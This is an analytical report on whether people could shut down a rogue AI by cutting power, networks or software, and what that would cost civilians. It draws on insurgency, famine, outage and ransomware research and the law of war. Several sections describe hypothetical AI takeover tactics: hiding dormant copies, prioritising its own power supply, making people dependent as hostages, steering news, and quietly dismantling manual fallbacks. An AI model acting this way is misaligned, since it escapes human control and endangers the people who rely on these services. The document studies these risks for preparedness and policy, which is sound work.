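Some Ukrainians blame their own side even for outages that the enemy causes. In a KIIS survey in late 2025, 31% said the main cause of the power cuts was their government's failure to prepare, according to 112.ua (2026). A survey published by the Kyiv Security Forum (2026) asked who was to blame for the long interruptions to electricity, water and heating, and allowed multiple answers. In February 2026, 78.7% named Russian troops and 46.5% named local authorities, up from 13.6% in December 2022. Anger at a council that had three years to buy generators is reasonable, and a resistance that had planned the outage itself would have even less excuse for failing to prepare.

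In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro compared civilian deaths in Iraqi districts between 2004 and 2009 with the number of insurgent attacks that followed. Attacks increased after the American-led coalition killed civilians and decreased after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro argue that civilians punish whichever side hurt them by choosing whether to give information to the coalition. If people who are angry with the insurgents report their hiding places and bombs, the insurgents can carry out fewer attacks.

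Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai found in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013) that the effect of harm on people's support depended on which side caused it. In 2011 they surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in the mainly Pashtun areas of Afghanistan. Asking directly about support for the Taliban would have been dangerous and unreliable, so they described the same policies to different groups, sometimes adding that the Taliban or the NATO-led force had endorsed them. They used the differences in approval to measure support for each side. Men whom the foreign force had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban, who were mostly Pashtun themselves, reduced support for the Taliban only slightly and did not increase support for the foreign force.

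The studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. After the Taliban kill his cousin, a villager may still say in an attitude survey that he prefers them, but he might also tell a soldier where they have buried a bomb, which would affect the number of attacks. The studies also covered different populations. Condra and Shapiro studied the whole of Iraq, including many people who had never supported the insurgency. In Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, they found no fall in attacks after insurgents killed civilians, which matches the Afghan result. People seem to forgive a good deal of harm from a movement they already regard as their own, while others turn against it.

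A resistance could therefore expect some tolerance among its supporters and much less elsewhere. Allied bombing in the Second World War killed about 60,000 French civilians, or 0.15% of the population, without turning most of the French against the Allies. But liberation was close by the time of the heaviest raids, and most of the victims' neighbours still had homes and food. The 2015 blackout of Crimea, by contrast, won the activists behind it no visible support from the people it affected.

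None of this research covers anything as large as a long blackout. In Iraq and Afghanistan, fighting usually killed a few people at a time, and survivors could often tell who was responsible. When someone dies in the sixth week of an outage because a pharmacy has closed, no one is obviously responsible. Some relatives would blame the AI for refusing to reconnect the power, and others the resistance for cutting it. If the AI controlled the news, it could influence which explanation most of them heard.

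### What hunger does to resistance

People may also stop resisting because they are too hungry to continue, even if they have not changed their minds. The best controlled evidence comes from the University of Minnesota, where the physiologist Ancel Keys studied 36 young conscientious objectors who had volunteered to go hungry. After three months of normal meals, they ate about 1,570 kilocalories a day for 24 weeks, from February to July 1945, and walked about 35 kilometres a week. They lost roughly a quarter of their body weight.

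The men became weak, cold, irritable and depressed. They thought and talked constantly about food and lost interest in almost everything else, including sex, politics and one another's company. They avoided making plans or decisions and gradually withdrew from group activities. Their ability to reason declined little on tests, so the main psychological damage was to their initiative. They could still do many of the things a resistance needs, but they no longer started them without prompting.

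These men had advantages that people in a long blackout would lack. They were young and healthy, lived in a heated building under medical supervision, and knew when the hunger would end. They also ate more than twice the official ration for the western Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45. But they had no enemy and nobody to feed. People who would otherwise stay in bed might keep active out of fear for their children, and an experiment on single men could not show that.

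Starving people have sometimes organised well. Dutch churches and local committees ran soup kitchens throughout the famine, and in April 1943 several hundred poorly armed Jews in the Warsaw ghetto fought the German forces who had come to deport them. But the Dutch organisers had some food to work with, and the fighters in Warsaw expected to die whether they fought or not. In Ireland in 1848, after three years of famine, an attempted rebellion ended after a single fight at a farmhouse. Hunger was only one of several reasons it failed, but most of the starving were too busy trying to survive to join.

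Hundreds of thousands of civilians starved during the German siege of Leningrad. In late November 1941, most civilians who were not manual workers received 125 grams of bread a day, while soldiers at the front received 500. The defence could continue because the authorities prioritised feeding soldiers over civilians. A resistance might have to do the same to stay active for more than a few months. It would then be taking food from people whose electricity it had cut off, which would test the loyalty of even its strongest supporters.

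### Leaders, members and the public

A single figure for how much loss a society will bear would hide differences between the people who order a sacrifice, those who carry it out and those who only live with it.

Leaders have often been willing to order almost any sacrifice. Võ Nguyên Giáp, who commanded North Vietnam's army, told the journalist Oriana Fallaci in 1969 that the war might last 50 years, and agreed that he had already lost half a million men. According to Mueller, the American commander, William Westmoreland, said that any American general with such losses "would have been sacked overnight". Both men led large armies in the same war, so the difference in the losses they could accept lay mostly in what their governments and publics would allow.

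The members of a movement may carry out some orders and refuse others. After a disastrous offensive in the spring of 1917, soldiers in nearly half of the French army's divisions mutinied. Most refused to make further attacks but went on defending their trenches. In 1945, German officials kept the war going while obstructing Hitler's order to destroy their country's industry. A resistance's engineers might gladly disable a data centre but refuse to sabotage the water supply of the town where their parents live. North Vietnam seems to have had less trouble of this kind. According to prisoner interviews cited by Mueller, its soldiers firmly believed they would win and attended regular self-criticism sessions meant to rid them of the fear of death.

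A public's unwillingness to bear more loss can end an ordinary war, but it would do little to limit the initial harm from sabotage. A government at war needs millions of people to serve in the army, work in factories and pay taxes, so it has to stop if enough of them refuse. A few dozen people might be able to cause a blackout without asking anyone, and the public could object only after the power was off.

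Afterwards the public could make it very hard for the resistance to continue. Even if people were as determined as Ukrainians said they were in October 2026, 15% would want to give in. In a city with 800,000 adults, that is 120,000 people. Most of them would probably do nothing, but any one of them could report a saboteur in return for food or a working heater.

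## Would sabotage hurt the AI systems more than the people?

People might suffer terrible losses and gain nothing if the AI recovers first. A resistance would therefore need to know how much a blackout would weaken the AI compared with the people fighting it, and the total damage doesn't show this.

Suppose a blackout halves people's capacity to resist, because so many of them are ill, hungry or busy looking after their families. If the blackout also removes 90% of the AI's capacity, people will be five times as strong relative to the AI as before. If it removes only 10%, their relative strength will fall by almost half. Nobody could measure either side's capacity this precisely, but a resistance could cause enormous damage and still end up further from winning.

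In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) applied a similar test to a high-altitude nuclear electromagnetic pulse. He argued that using one would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its aims than to humanity's efforts to survive. If the AI could carry on with shielded robots or restore itself from backups, people would have crippled the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight it.

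### What each side needs, and how long it can wait

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five things an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and a power supply. He ranks them roughly by how much their shutdown would hurt people, from data centres (least) to power (most). People and AI both need electricity, but they can go without it for different lengths of time. The times for AI in the table are rough because they depend on each site's equipment and how much of its upkeep is automated.

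| Need | How long each side can wait | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| People: warmth in freezing weather | Hours to days | Illness and death, especially among older people |
| People: water | Three or four days | Death |
| People: food | One or two months | Death |
| AI: electricity from the grid | Often hours or days on backup supply, longer with more fuel | Computers stop until power returns |
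| AI: spare parts and new chips | Months to years | Capacity gradually shrinks |
| AI: human labour | Perhaps weeks to years | Breakdowns go unrepaired |

A computer that loses power can usually start again later, and a stored copy of an AI could last for years. An AI can't do anything while its computers are off, so a blackout might still give people time to act, but those people would be getting weaker the whole time.

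People might also be unable to end the blackout safely. Gruetzemacher warns that if they restored services before removing the AI, they would face the same threat again. An AI that had expected a shutdown might have hidden dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices. Each day, people would have to choose whether to stay without water and heating or risk the AI's return. Gruetzemacher suggests they could restore power but leave networks disconnected indefinitely. He doubts they would, because the AI would probably stay hidden and reconnecting would be very tempting.

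*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington in which this strategy failed. After an AI went rogue, the players unplugged all the servers internationally, but this took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed afterwards that it would probably find a way to expand its power again. That was a guess about an imaginary AI, so it doesn't prove that a real shutdown would fail, but it does show that informed people can imagine people suffering all the harm of a shutdown without stopping the AI.

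Over several years, sabotage could hurt AIs more than people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, points out that AIs without human help would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, buildings and chips they run on. To keep growing, they would also have to mine raw materials and make new chips. They wouldn't need to do all of this at once. People would need water within the week, but AIs could use their existing chips for years if they were confident they could replace them before too many failed.

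### Who gets the electricity that is left

In an ordinary shortage, human operators and governments decide who keeps their electricity, and they usually try to protect hospitals. An AI that runs the grid can put its own supply first, much as the Germans kept their own trains running during the Dutch railway strike.

Suppose data centres use 5% of a country's electricity, and sabotage removes 60% of the supply. An AI that controlled where the remaining electricity went would run all the data centres at full power, leaving 35% of the original supply for everyone else. Under these assumptions, the data centres would lose no power until the country had lost more than 95% of its electricity.

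A real grid is less flexible, because power lines have limited capacity and some of the surviving electricity would be in the wrong place. An AI that needed human workers would also have to leave enough electricity to keep them alive. But the example still shows why a shortage could hurt people long before it hurt the AI, even if both depended on the same grid. The AI's share of electricity use is therefore a poor guide to how much of the suffering it would bear.

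### Three last resorts

Vermeer examined three responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. He chose them because the United States could conceivably use them quickly, without other countries' help, and with worldwide effect. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" in discussions of AI catastrophe, and he wanted to know whether they could work.

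A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could cause massive damage to the infrastructure people depend on, and nobody can know how well it would work against an AI without setting one off. Buildings weaken the pulse, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid could be more vulnerable, so the pulse might leave many of the AI's computers intact while destroying the electricity supply they share with people. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that a HEMP may not be a viable option.

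An internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the systems that run critical infrastructure. It probably wouldn't be complete, because the internet has many alternative routes, and a capable AI might find connections that people couldn't use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate them, so this option could also hurt them more than it hurt the AI.

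The specialised tools would also be AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would track it down and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage to infrastructure. But nobody has shown that they would work, and they might get out of control too. A hunter restricted tightly enough to be safe might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, although people could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could. Digital vermin would presumably also slow down computers in hospitals and waterworks, so even this option could kill people.

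| Option | Harm to people | Reliability against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| HEMP | Massive damage to infrastructure, risk of nuclear retaliation | Highly uncertain |
| Internet shutdown | Severe disruption of essential services | Unlikely to be complete, and would not remove the AI |
| Specialised AI tools | Probably least, but the tools could get out of control | Speculative, perhaps the best of the three |

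Vermeer reasonably concludes that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and agree on joint plans before one happens. But his study is preliminary, and he deliberately leaves out local measures. He notes that where people can identify specific targets, other responses would probably do less collateral damage. His pessimism about worldwide measures therefore doesn't show that every attempt to stop an AI would hurt people more than it would hurt the AI.

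### What people chose in an exercise

Participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which simulated a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, preferred more limited measures. The four runs that Smith and colleagues describe involved 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In the scenario, the attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants did not learn until the second half, set a week later, that AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

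In every run, participants wanted to shut down the systems that looked most dangerous or most vulnerable, but they doubted that the government could. They wanted plans for targeted shutdowns that would avoid catastrophic effects on residents, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care. Their suggestions for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

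Two of the four groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy systems the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement. This part of the exercise was closest to a resistance's situation, and the objection is serious because people acting alone would rarely know what else depended on the machine they were destroying.

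The participants' preference for limited measures is only modest evidence of what leaders would do. Each session lasted two hours, nobody's family was in danger, and the participants still had a working government to advise. The AI's motives were also unknown, which made it hard to argue for drastic measures. A resistance that had already lost control of the state would have fewer limited measures available.

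### A plan that accepts catastrophe

Gruetzemacher sets out when a government should accept catastrophic harm to its own side. His framework sorts responses into three classes by severity. Class 0 disrupts a single data centre at most. Class 1 significantly restricts infrastructure, for example by shutting down networks or groups of data centres. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and production, over a wide area.

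He describes Class 2 as accepting "catastrophic collateral damage" to prevent an existential outcome, such as human extinction. He expects it to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. This is a judgement, and he doesn't estimate how many would die, but it is consistent with the studies of long outages. He would reserve Class 2 for when humanity was about to lose power over its future, and would require approval at the highest political level.

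Under Gruetzemacher's rule for proportionality, a response is warranted once the incident does about as much damage as the response would. This rules out blacking out a continent to stop a costly nuisance, but it doesn't account for the chance that the response will fail. If a shutdown would kill 100 million people and had a one-in-four chance of stopping the AI, it would save lives on average only if the AI would otherwise kill more than 400 million. Vermeer's doubts about the available tools suggest the chance of success could be low, so the threshold should be considerably higher than the rule implies.

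An AI that planned to kill people suddenly might do little damage beforehand, so a government that waited for damage to reach a threshold could respond too late. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real before anyone orders a Class 2 response, but he admits this may be hard to get quickly.

These proposals come from a small group of researchers. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. They agree that the harm would be catastrophic, but these are not three independent findings.

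### The hostage argument

People's dependence on an AI could protect it even if it never threatened anyone, because shutting it down would cut off services that keep them alive. *Can't we just unplug it?* treats dependence as one reason an AI may be hard to unplug, and asks who "we" are and how we would agree to do it. A dialysis patient who relies on the AI, for example, would probably disagree with a saboteur about shutting it down.

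An AI might also create this protection deliberately. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that builds trust, gathers resources and makes humanity critically dependent on it before it acts. By then, switching it off could kill a large part of the population. This strategy is hypothetical, but people could become just as dependent without any AI planning it, as Kaczynski expected.

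The usual reply is that sabotage would endanger the AI too. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that if everyone in a society like today's suddenly died, the AI would probably be doomed as well. People run the power stations it uses and make the parts that keep those stations working. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, adds that much of the necessary knowledge isn't in any textbook. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

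An AI that depends on human workers has a good reason to keep some people alive, but not necessarily everyone. If it needed 50 million workers, they would be about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and others to support them, so the AI might need many more people, but that could still leave out billions. An AI that controlled food and electricity could supply the people it needed and let the others go without. A long blackout that killed skilled workers would damage the AI, but it might protect those workers better than anyone else.

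The number of people AI needs could also shrink, so a resistance can't safely assume that this need will last. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to sustain itself without any people within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands or last as long without repair. But he accepts that an AI could run a society much earlier if enough people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He hopes nobody would put up with that. Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs only a few thousand people, because it might be able to coerce or recruit that many.

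Gruetzemacher suggests making people better able to survive a shutdown, above all by preparing food supplies. Leaders would then be more willing to order one, which might deter an AI from trying to take control. The preparations would reduce the harm even if they did not deter an AI. Deterrence is less certain, because an AI might act before people were ready, and an AI that already controlled the warehouses could empty them.

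### How this applies to different opponents

If an AI intends to kill everyone, the hostage argument protects it only until people find out. The reply is more useful here, because such an AI would have reason to wait until it could survive without people. That might give people years to stop it, if they recognised the danger. Vermeer's paper and Gruetzemacher's Class 2 are mainly about threats of this severity.

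At first, people would have reason not to sabotage an indifferent AI because they depended on its services, but that reason would weaken as the services decayed. The AI would also need workers, but this would restrain it only if it planned far enough ahead to recognize that need. An AI that pursued a narrow aim without such planning could ruin the industry it relied on, which would harm both the AI and people.

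The hostage argument is strongest when the AI rules people and keeps them alive, because people then have the most to lose from sabotage. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. It would then have a practical reason to look after at least its workers. Gruetzemacher's framework could still allow a Class 2 shutdown to prevent such a takeover, since imminent disempowerment is one of his grounds for a shutdown. Billions of people would then lose food, water and medicine, which the AI might have kept supplying if it had taken over.

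## Could the AI be removed while services keep running?

People could in principle remove an AI from a water system without damaging the pumps. Broken equipment can take a long time to replace, even years for a large transformer. If a waterworks loses only its software, the pumps and pipes still work, and trained people may be able to run them by hand or with simple controls. This ability, known as manual fallback, could greatly reduce the death toll by shortening the outage. At one excess death per 100,000 people per day, roughly the rate in real outages, a city of a million would lose two or three people in six hours without power and about 300 in a month.

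### How much AI runs today

In late 2026, the people who run infrastructure mostly use AI for advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes machine learning as support for control-room staff at ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. The software gives them forecasts and recommendations, and they decide what to do. Electricity companies also use AI to predict demand and choose which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*), and for inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*).

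Nobody seems to have a full count of these uses. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's regulators began an audit of how its gas, water and electricity companies use AI, and warned of a "growing dependency". The companies may not know much more than the regulators. An expert told Wilden that most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Wilden reports that this is holding back wider use, but governments want AI to be used more. The US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

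In hospitals, too, people make most of the decisions. By mid-2025, US regulators had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but most of these help doctors read scans. Water companies use AI to look for leaks and plan pumping. Warehouses rely on AI more heavily. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had a million robots and a new AI model to coordinate their movements, a job no human dispatcher could do at that scale.

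Conventional software has made many small decisions without people for decades, such as adjusting the output of a power grid's generators every few seconds. If Texas removed all the AI from its grid tomorrow, this older software would keep running and the operators would mainly have worse forecasts. The scenario in which people have lost control assumes instead that AI makes the daily decisions and may have replaced the older software as well. After removing the AI, people would then need to reinstall the older software or do its work themselves.

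### What happens when only the software fails

The largest recent test happened by accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed repairs in person, so recovery took days. Electricity and water were still available almost everywhere.

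Researchers at the University of California San Diego measured the effect on American hospitals by checking which of their online services responded before, during and after the failure. In JAMA Network Open in 2025, they reported disruptions at 759 of about 2,200 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to medical records and scans. Most services came back within six hours. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals. The study measured how far the failure spread and did not count deaths.

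Research on ransomware does count deaths. Ransomware is malicious software that attackers use to lock an organisation's computers until it pays them. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on hospitals to Medicare records, covering 74 attacks at 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The clearest evidence comes from patients already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack could not have affected which of them were admitted.

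The published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that these patients' risk of dying in hospital rose by 34% to 38%. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

The size of the rise in hospital deaths depends on which hospitals are used for comparison. In their earlier draft, McGlave and colleagues found a rise of 21%, or 0.77 percentage points, compared with other hospitals in the same state, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Compared with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, the rise was 36%, or 1.2 points. The two estimates amount to roughly one extra death for every 80 to 130 Medicare patients in hospital at the time. They found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of those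 who died in hospital might otherwise have gone home and died soon afterwards.

The hospitals still had electricity, buildings and about as many staff as usual, but doctors couldn't see a patient's history or test results. Revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging fell by 44% in the first week. In the 31 attacks that newspapers had linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths among patients already admitted rose by between 36% and 55%.

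Nearby hospitals also limited the harm by taking in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at those nearby hospitals. This was harder in the countryside. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that patients of an attacked rural hospital were four to seven times further from an alternative than those of an urban one. If people removed AI from every hospital in a country on the same day, patients would have no unaffected hospital nearby. The effect could be considerably worse than in the ransomware data, even if the power stayed on.

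An outage in Australia shows how a small software problem can disable a vital service without anyone noticing. On 18 September 2025, engineers were upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic, for the phone company Optus and had finished 15. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer then took the sixteenth out of service as a precaution, without first diverting its calls. Ordinary calls switched to another route automatically (RNZ, 2025), but calls to the emergency number, 000, did not.

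James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed during an Optus outage of almost 14 hours. Optus and its contractor took 13 hours to understand the problem, then fixed it within minutes. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure, and engineers assumed that an alert was a side effect of an upgrade. Optus first told the government the fault might have affected up to ten calls. Police linked two deaths to the failed calls, according to The Nightly (2026), while DITRDCSA, the federal department responsible for communications, counted three. The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duty to connect emergency calls.

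Phones could fall back to another company's network, but James reports that only 66 callers got through this way. Some phones took 40 to 60 seconds to switch, and callers heard only silence while they waited, so many presumably hung up. A fallback can therefore work as designed and still fail most of the people who need it if nobody has told them how it works.

Two or three deaths in 14 hours is a small number compared with the deaths in any of the long blackouts. But the engineers at Optus were trying to keep the network running, and they knew its design. People who removed an AI from a network it had designed and managed would be more likely to cut off something important by mistake, and they might take longer than 13 hours to find the mistake.

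### Restoring power by hand

Ukraine provides the best example of manual fallback on a power grid. On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors. The companies could not rely on their control software, so they sent staff to the substations to switch the power back on by hand, and everyone had electricity again within about six hours. The companies operated with limited automation for months, which was slower and needed more people, but their customers had light and heat. A company that could not operate its network without software might have left its customers without power until it repaired its computers.

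The recovery was quick partly because of conditions that a resistance might not have. The equipment was undamaged, and the companies still had enough staff who knew how to operate it by hand. The rest of the country's grid could supply electricity, and nobody tried to stop the crews on their way to the substations.

### Why fallback decays

The time needed to restore service depends heavily on how many staff are available. Suppose a distributor has 400 unstaffed substations, and a crew needs an hour to reach each one and switch it on. With 80 crews, the job takes five hours. If the company has cut back to ten crews, which would have looked sensible while the software worked and made the others unnecessary, the job takes 40 hours of continuous work.

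Operators' skills also decline. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that would have kept operators in practice, but leaves them to handle emergencies, which demand more skill.

Later studies support this but suggest that some skills last longer than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off more and more of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual display, deciding what to do next and recognising instruments that had failed. Similarly, an engineer who has not run a waterworks by hand for ten years might remember how to open a valve but not be sure which one.

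AI seems to have a similar effect on doctors, possibly within months. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology looked at 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the fall.

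Employers lose knowledge when workers retire, but retirees can sometimes come back. After a ransomware attack on the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants switched to manual operation, and retired workers returned to help. The company still lost tens of millions of dollars, and in another 20 years few of its retirees will remember how to work manually.

Simple equipment also disappears. British phone companies plan to finish closing the old copper telephone network by January 2027. A corded phone on that network works in a power cut because the exchange supplies its electricity, but the digital replacement needs power in the home. There are good reasons for each such change. Old copper lines, for example, are expensive to maintain.

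Some systems may never have had a manual version. Controllers could once balance a grid by telephoning a few dozen power stations, but that method can't work for millions of home batteries and solar panels. The grid engineers' association CIGRÉ warns that with less human oversight, operators may understand less about how AI's decisions affect the network. If AI had designed the system and run it for years, operators might have no manual method to return to and would have to invent one during the emergency.

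### What could lower the cost in advance

The cheapest preparation is a store of food and water at home. The European Union wants its citizens to be able to manage for at least three days, Sweden and Norway recommend a week, and Germany recommends ten days. These supplies give engineers time to get the pumps working before anyone is in danger. But the people least able to follow the recommendations, such as those who are poor or frail, are often the most at risk. Germany's recommended ten-day supply includes about two litres of drink per person per day, which is enough to survive on but leaves little for washing.

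National stocks last longer, though official targets can overstate how long. Norway plans to store 82,500 tonnes of grain by 2029, which the government describes as three months' consumption. That is about 15 kilograms for each of its 5.5 million people, enough for 25 days if they ate nothing else. EU countries must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is more. A government could make this oil last much longer by reserving it for farms, hospitals and food deliveries.

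The main preparation for hospitals is to practice working without computers. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits most large American hospitals, advised them to plan for losing critical technology for four weeks or longer. That seems about right for a ransomware attack, since patient numbers recovered within three weeks, but it may be too short if a hospital can't get safe replacement software at all.

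Simple backup controls would help most with water and electricity. In 2019 the US Congress approved a pilot programme of about $10 million to study, among other things, whether the grid could use analogue or manual devices to protect its most important systems. The idea came partly from Ukraine's experience. The money could pay for research, but not for installing the devices across the country's tens of thousands of substations.

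Local power supplies that can run without the main grid cost far more. In 2018 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory put the typical cost of a microgrid, a small network that can disconnect from the main grid, at roughly $2 million to $4 million per megawatt. Suppose a city of a million people wanted 100 megawatts for its hospitals, waterworks, phone network and some heated shelters. This is less than a tenth of what an American city that size normally uses, and it would cost $200 million to $400 million, or $200 to $400 per resident, before fuel and upkeep. Rooftop solar panels are a cheaper start, but most switch off when the grid fails unless the owner has bought extra equipment.

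| Preparation | Target or cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water at home | Three days (EU) to ten days (Germany) | Many households have less |
| Norwegian grain reserve | 82,500 tonnes by 2029 | 25 days if people eat nothing else |
| EU oil stocks | At least 90 days of net imports | Somebody has to deliver the fuel |
| Hospital plans for working without computers | Four weeks or longer | Staff need regular practice |
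| US research on simple grid controls | About $10 million | Pays for a pilot only |
| Microgrids for essential services | $200 to $400 per resident | Covers under a tenth of normal demand |

Few governments would spend this much only because AI might one day seize control, but the spending is much easier to justify because most of it would also help in storms, wars and ordinary software failures. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, because companies are adding AI to systems that are already too complex and closely connected for anyone to foresee every failure. Countries that cope better could then gain more from AI in the long run than those that adopted it first. In his illustration, a latecomer whose losses from accidents are 5% lower eventually overtakes the leader. The numbers are invented, so they show only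 that this could happen, but the possibility gives governments a selfish reason to prepare.

### Would the preparations survive a loss of control?

Food stored in millions of kitchens is probably the hardest preparation for an AI to take away, because the AI would have to send robots or people to every home. A national reserve is easier to take, and if the AI also falsified the records, officials might not find out until they checked the silos.

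An AI can't reprogram a valve that only a person can turn, but it might be able to stop that person. The Ukrainian crews worked far from their opponents, whereas an AI that commanded police or robots could guard the substations. Manual fallback is therefore most useful if people have already shut the AI down, or if the AI can't physically defend its position.

Finding safe replacement software could also be hard. During the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, customers knew which update was faulty and could return to a version they trusted. If an AI had spent years writing and maintaining a water company's software, the company's engineers might not know whether any of their backups were safe. They could keep an older version offline, on computers the AI had never used, but it would stop matching the equipment as the company replaced its pumps and sensors.

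The AI might be able to remove these preparations without attacking them. It could recommend closing a control room that staff had not used for five years, or selling emergency generators that were expensive to maintain. The savings would be real, and managers already make such decisions without AI. If most companies can't reconstruct why their AI recommended something, they would struggle to distinguish ordinary cost-cutting from a plan to remove their fallback.

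Regular drills would give people a better chance of noticing gaps in their preparations. If a waterworks had to run by hand for one day each year, its managers would soon find out whether they had too few trained staff or a valve had rusted shut. But an AI could learn from the same drill which preparations to undermine. Drills also carry some risk for the public, especially in hospitals, where the ransomware studies suggest that losing computers can kill patients. A hospital can reduce that danger by practising in one ward at a time and keeping the computers ready to switch back on, options it would not have in a real loss of control.

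## When could such losses be justified, and who may decide?

If people can't remove an AI without cutting off their own power and water, they have to decide whether to remove it anyway. The law of war has rules for armies that destroy things their own civilians need to survive, and philosophers disagree about when rescuers may harm the people they are rescuing. Hardly any of this law or philosophy is about AI, so applying it takes some guesswork.

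### What the law of war allows

The main rule is Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. It forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also forbids destroying or disabling things civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and waterworks, in order to deny the population or the enemy the sustenance they provide. The reason for denying sustenance doesn't matter, so a commander who wrecks a well to deprive villagers of water breaks the rule even if the aim is only to make them leave.

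Power stations aren't on the list, but it gives only examples. *Specific methods of warfare* (2016), a textbook chapter by the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, mentions an argument that the article also protects power plants that supply electricity to water pumps.

Article 54 has a narrow exception for scorched earth. A party defending its national territory against invasion may destroy these things, but only on territory it controls and where "imperative military necessity" requires it. Some governments wanted to keep this option. According to the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 54*, a collection of military manuals and official statements, a Swedish delegate told the treaty conference in 1975 that scorched earth against an invader was "a deep-rooted practice".

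A resistance living under an AI would probably fail the test of control. The British manual limits the exception to the parts of a country that its defenders hold, and the Swedish one adds that defenders may not bomb enemy-occupied areas to hinder civilians' supplies. Under Article 49, the rules on attacks also apply in a country's own territory while an enemy controls it. China's government held the Yellow River dike when its soldiers broke it in 1938, so it could at least have tried to invoke the modern exception, whereas a Dutch resistance group that destroyed a waterworks behind German lines in 1944 could not have.

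A government would have a better case if it still commanded its army and police and the AI controlled only the software, because it could argue that the territory was under its own control. But it would also have to argue that an AI built in its own country was an invader, which is far from the usual meaning of the word.

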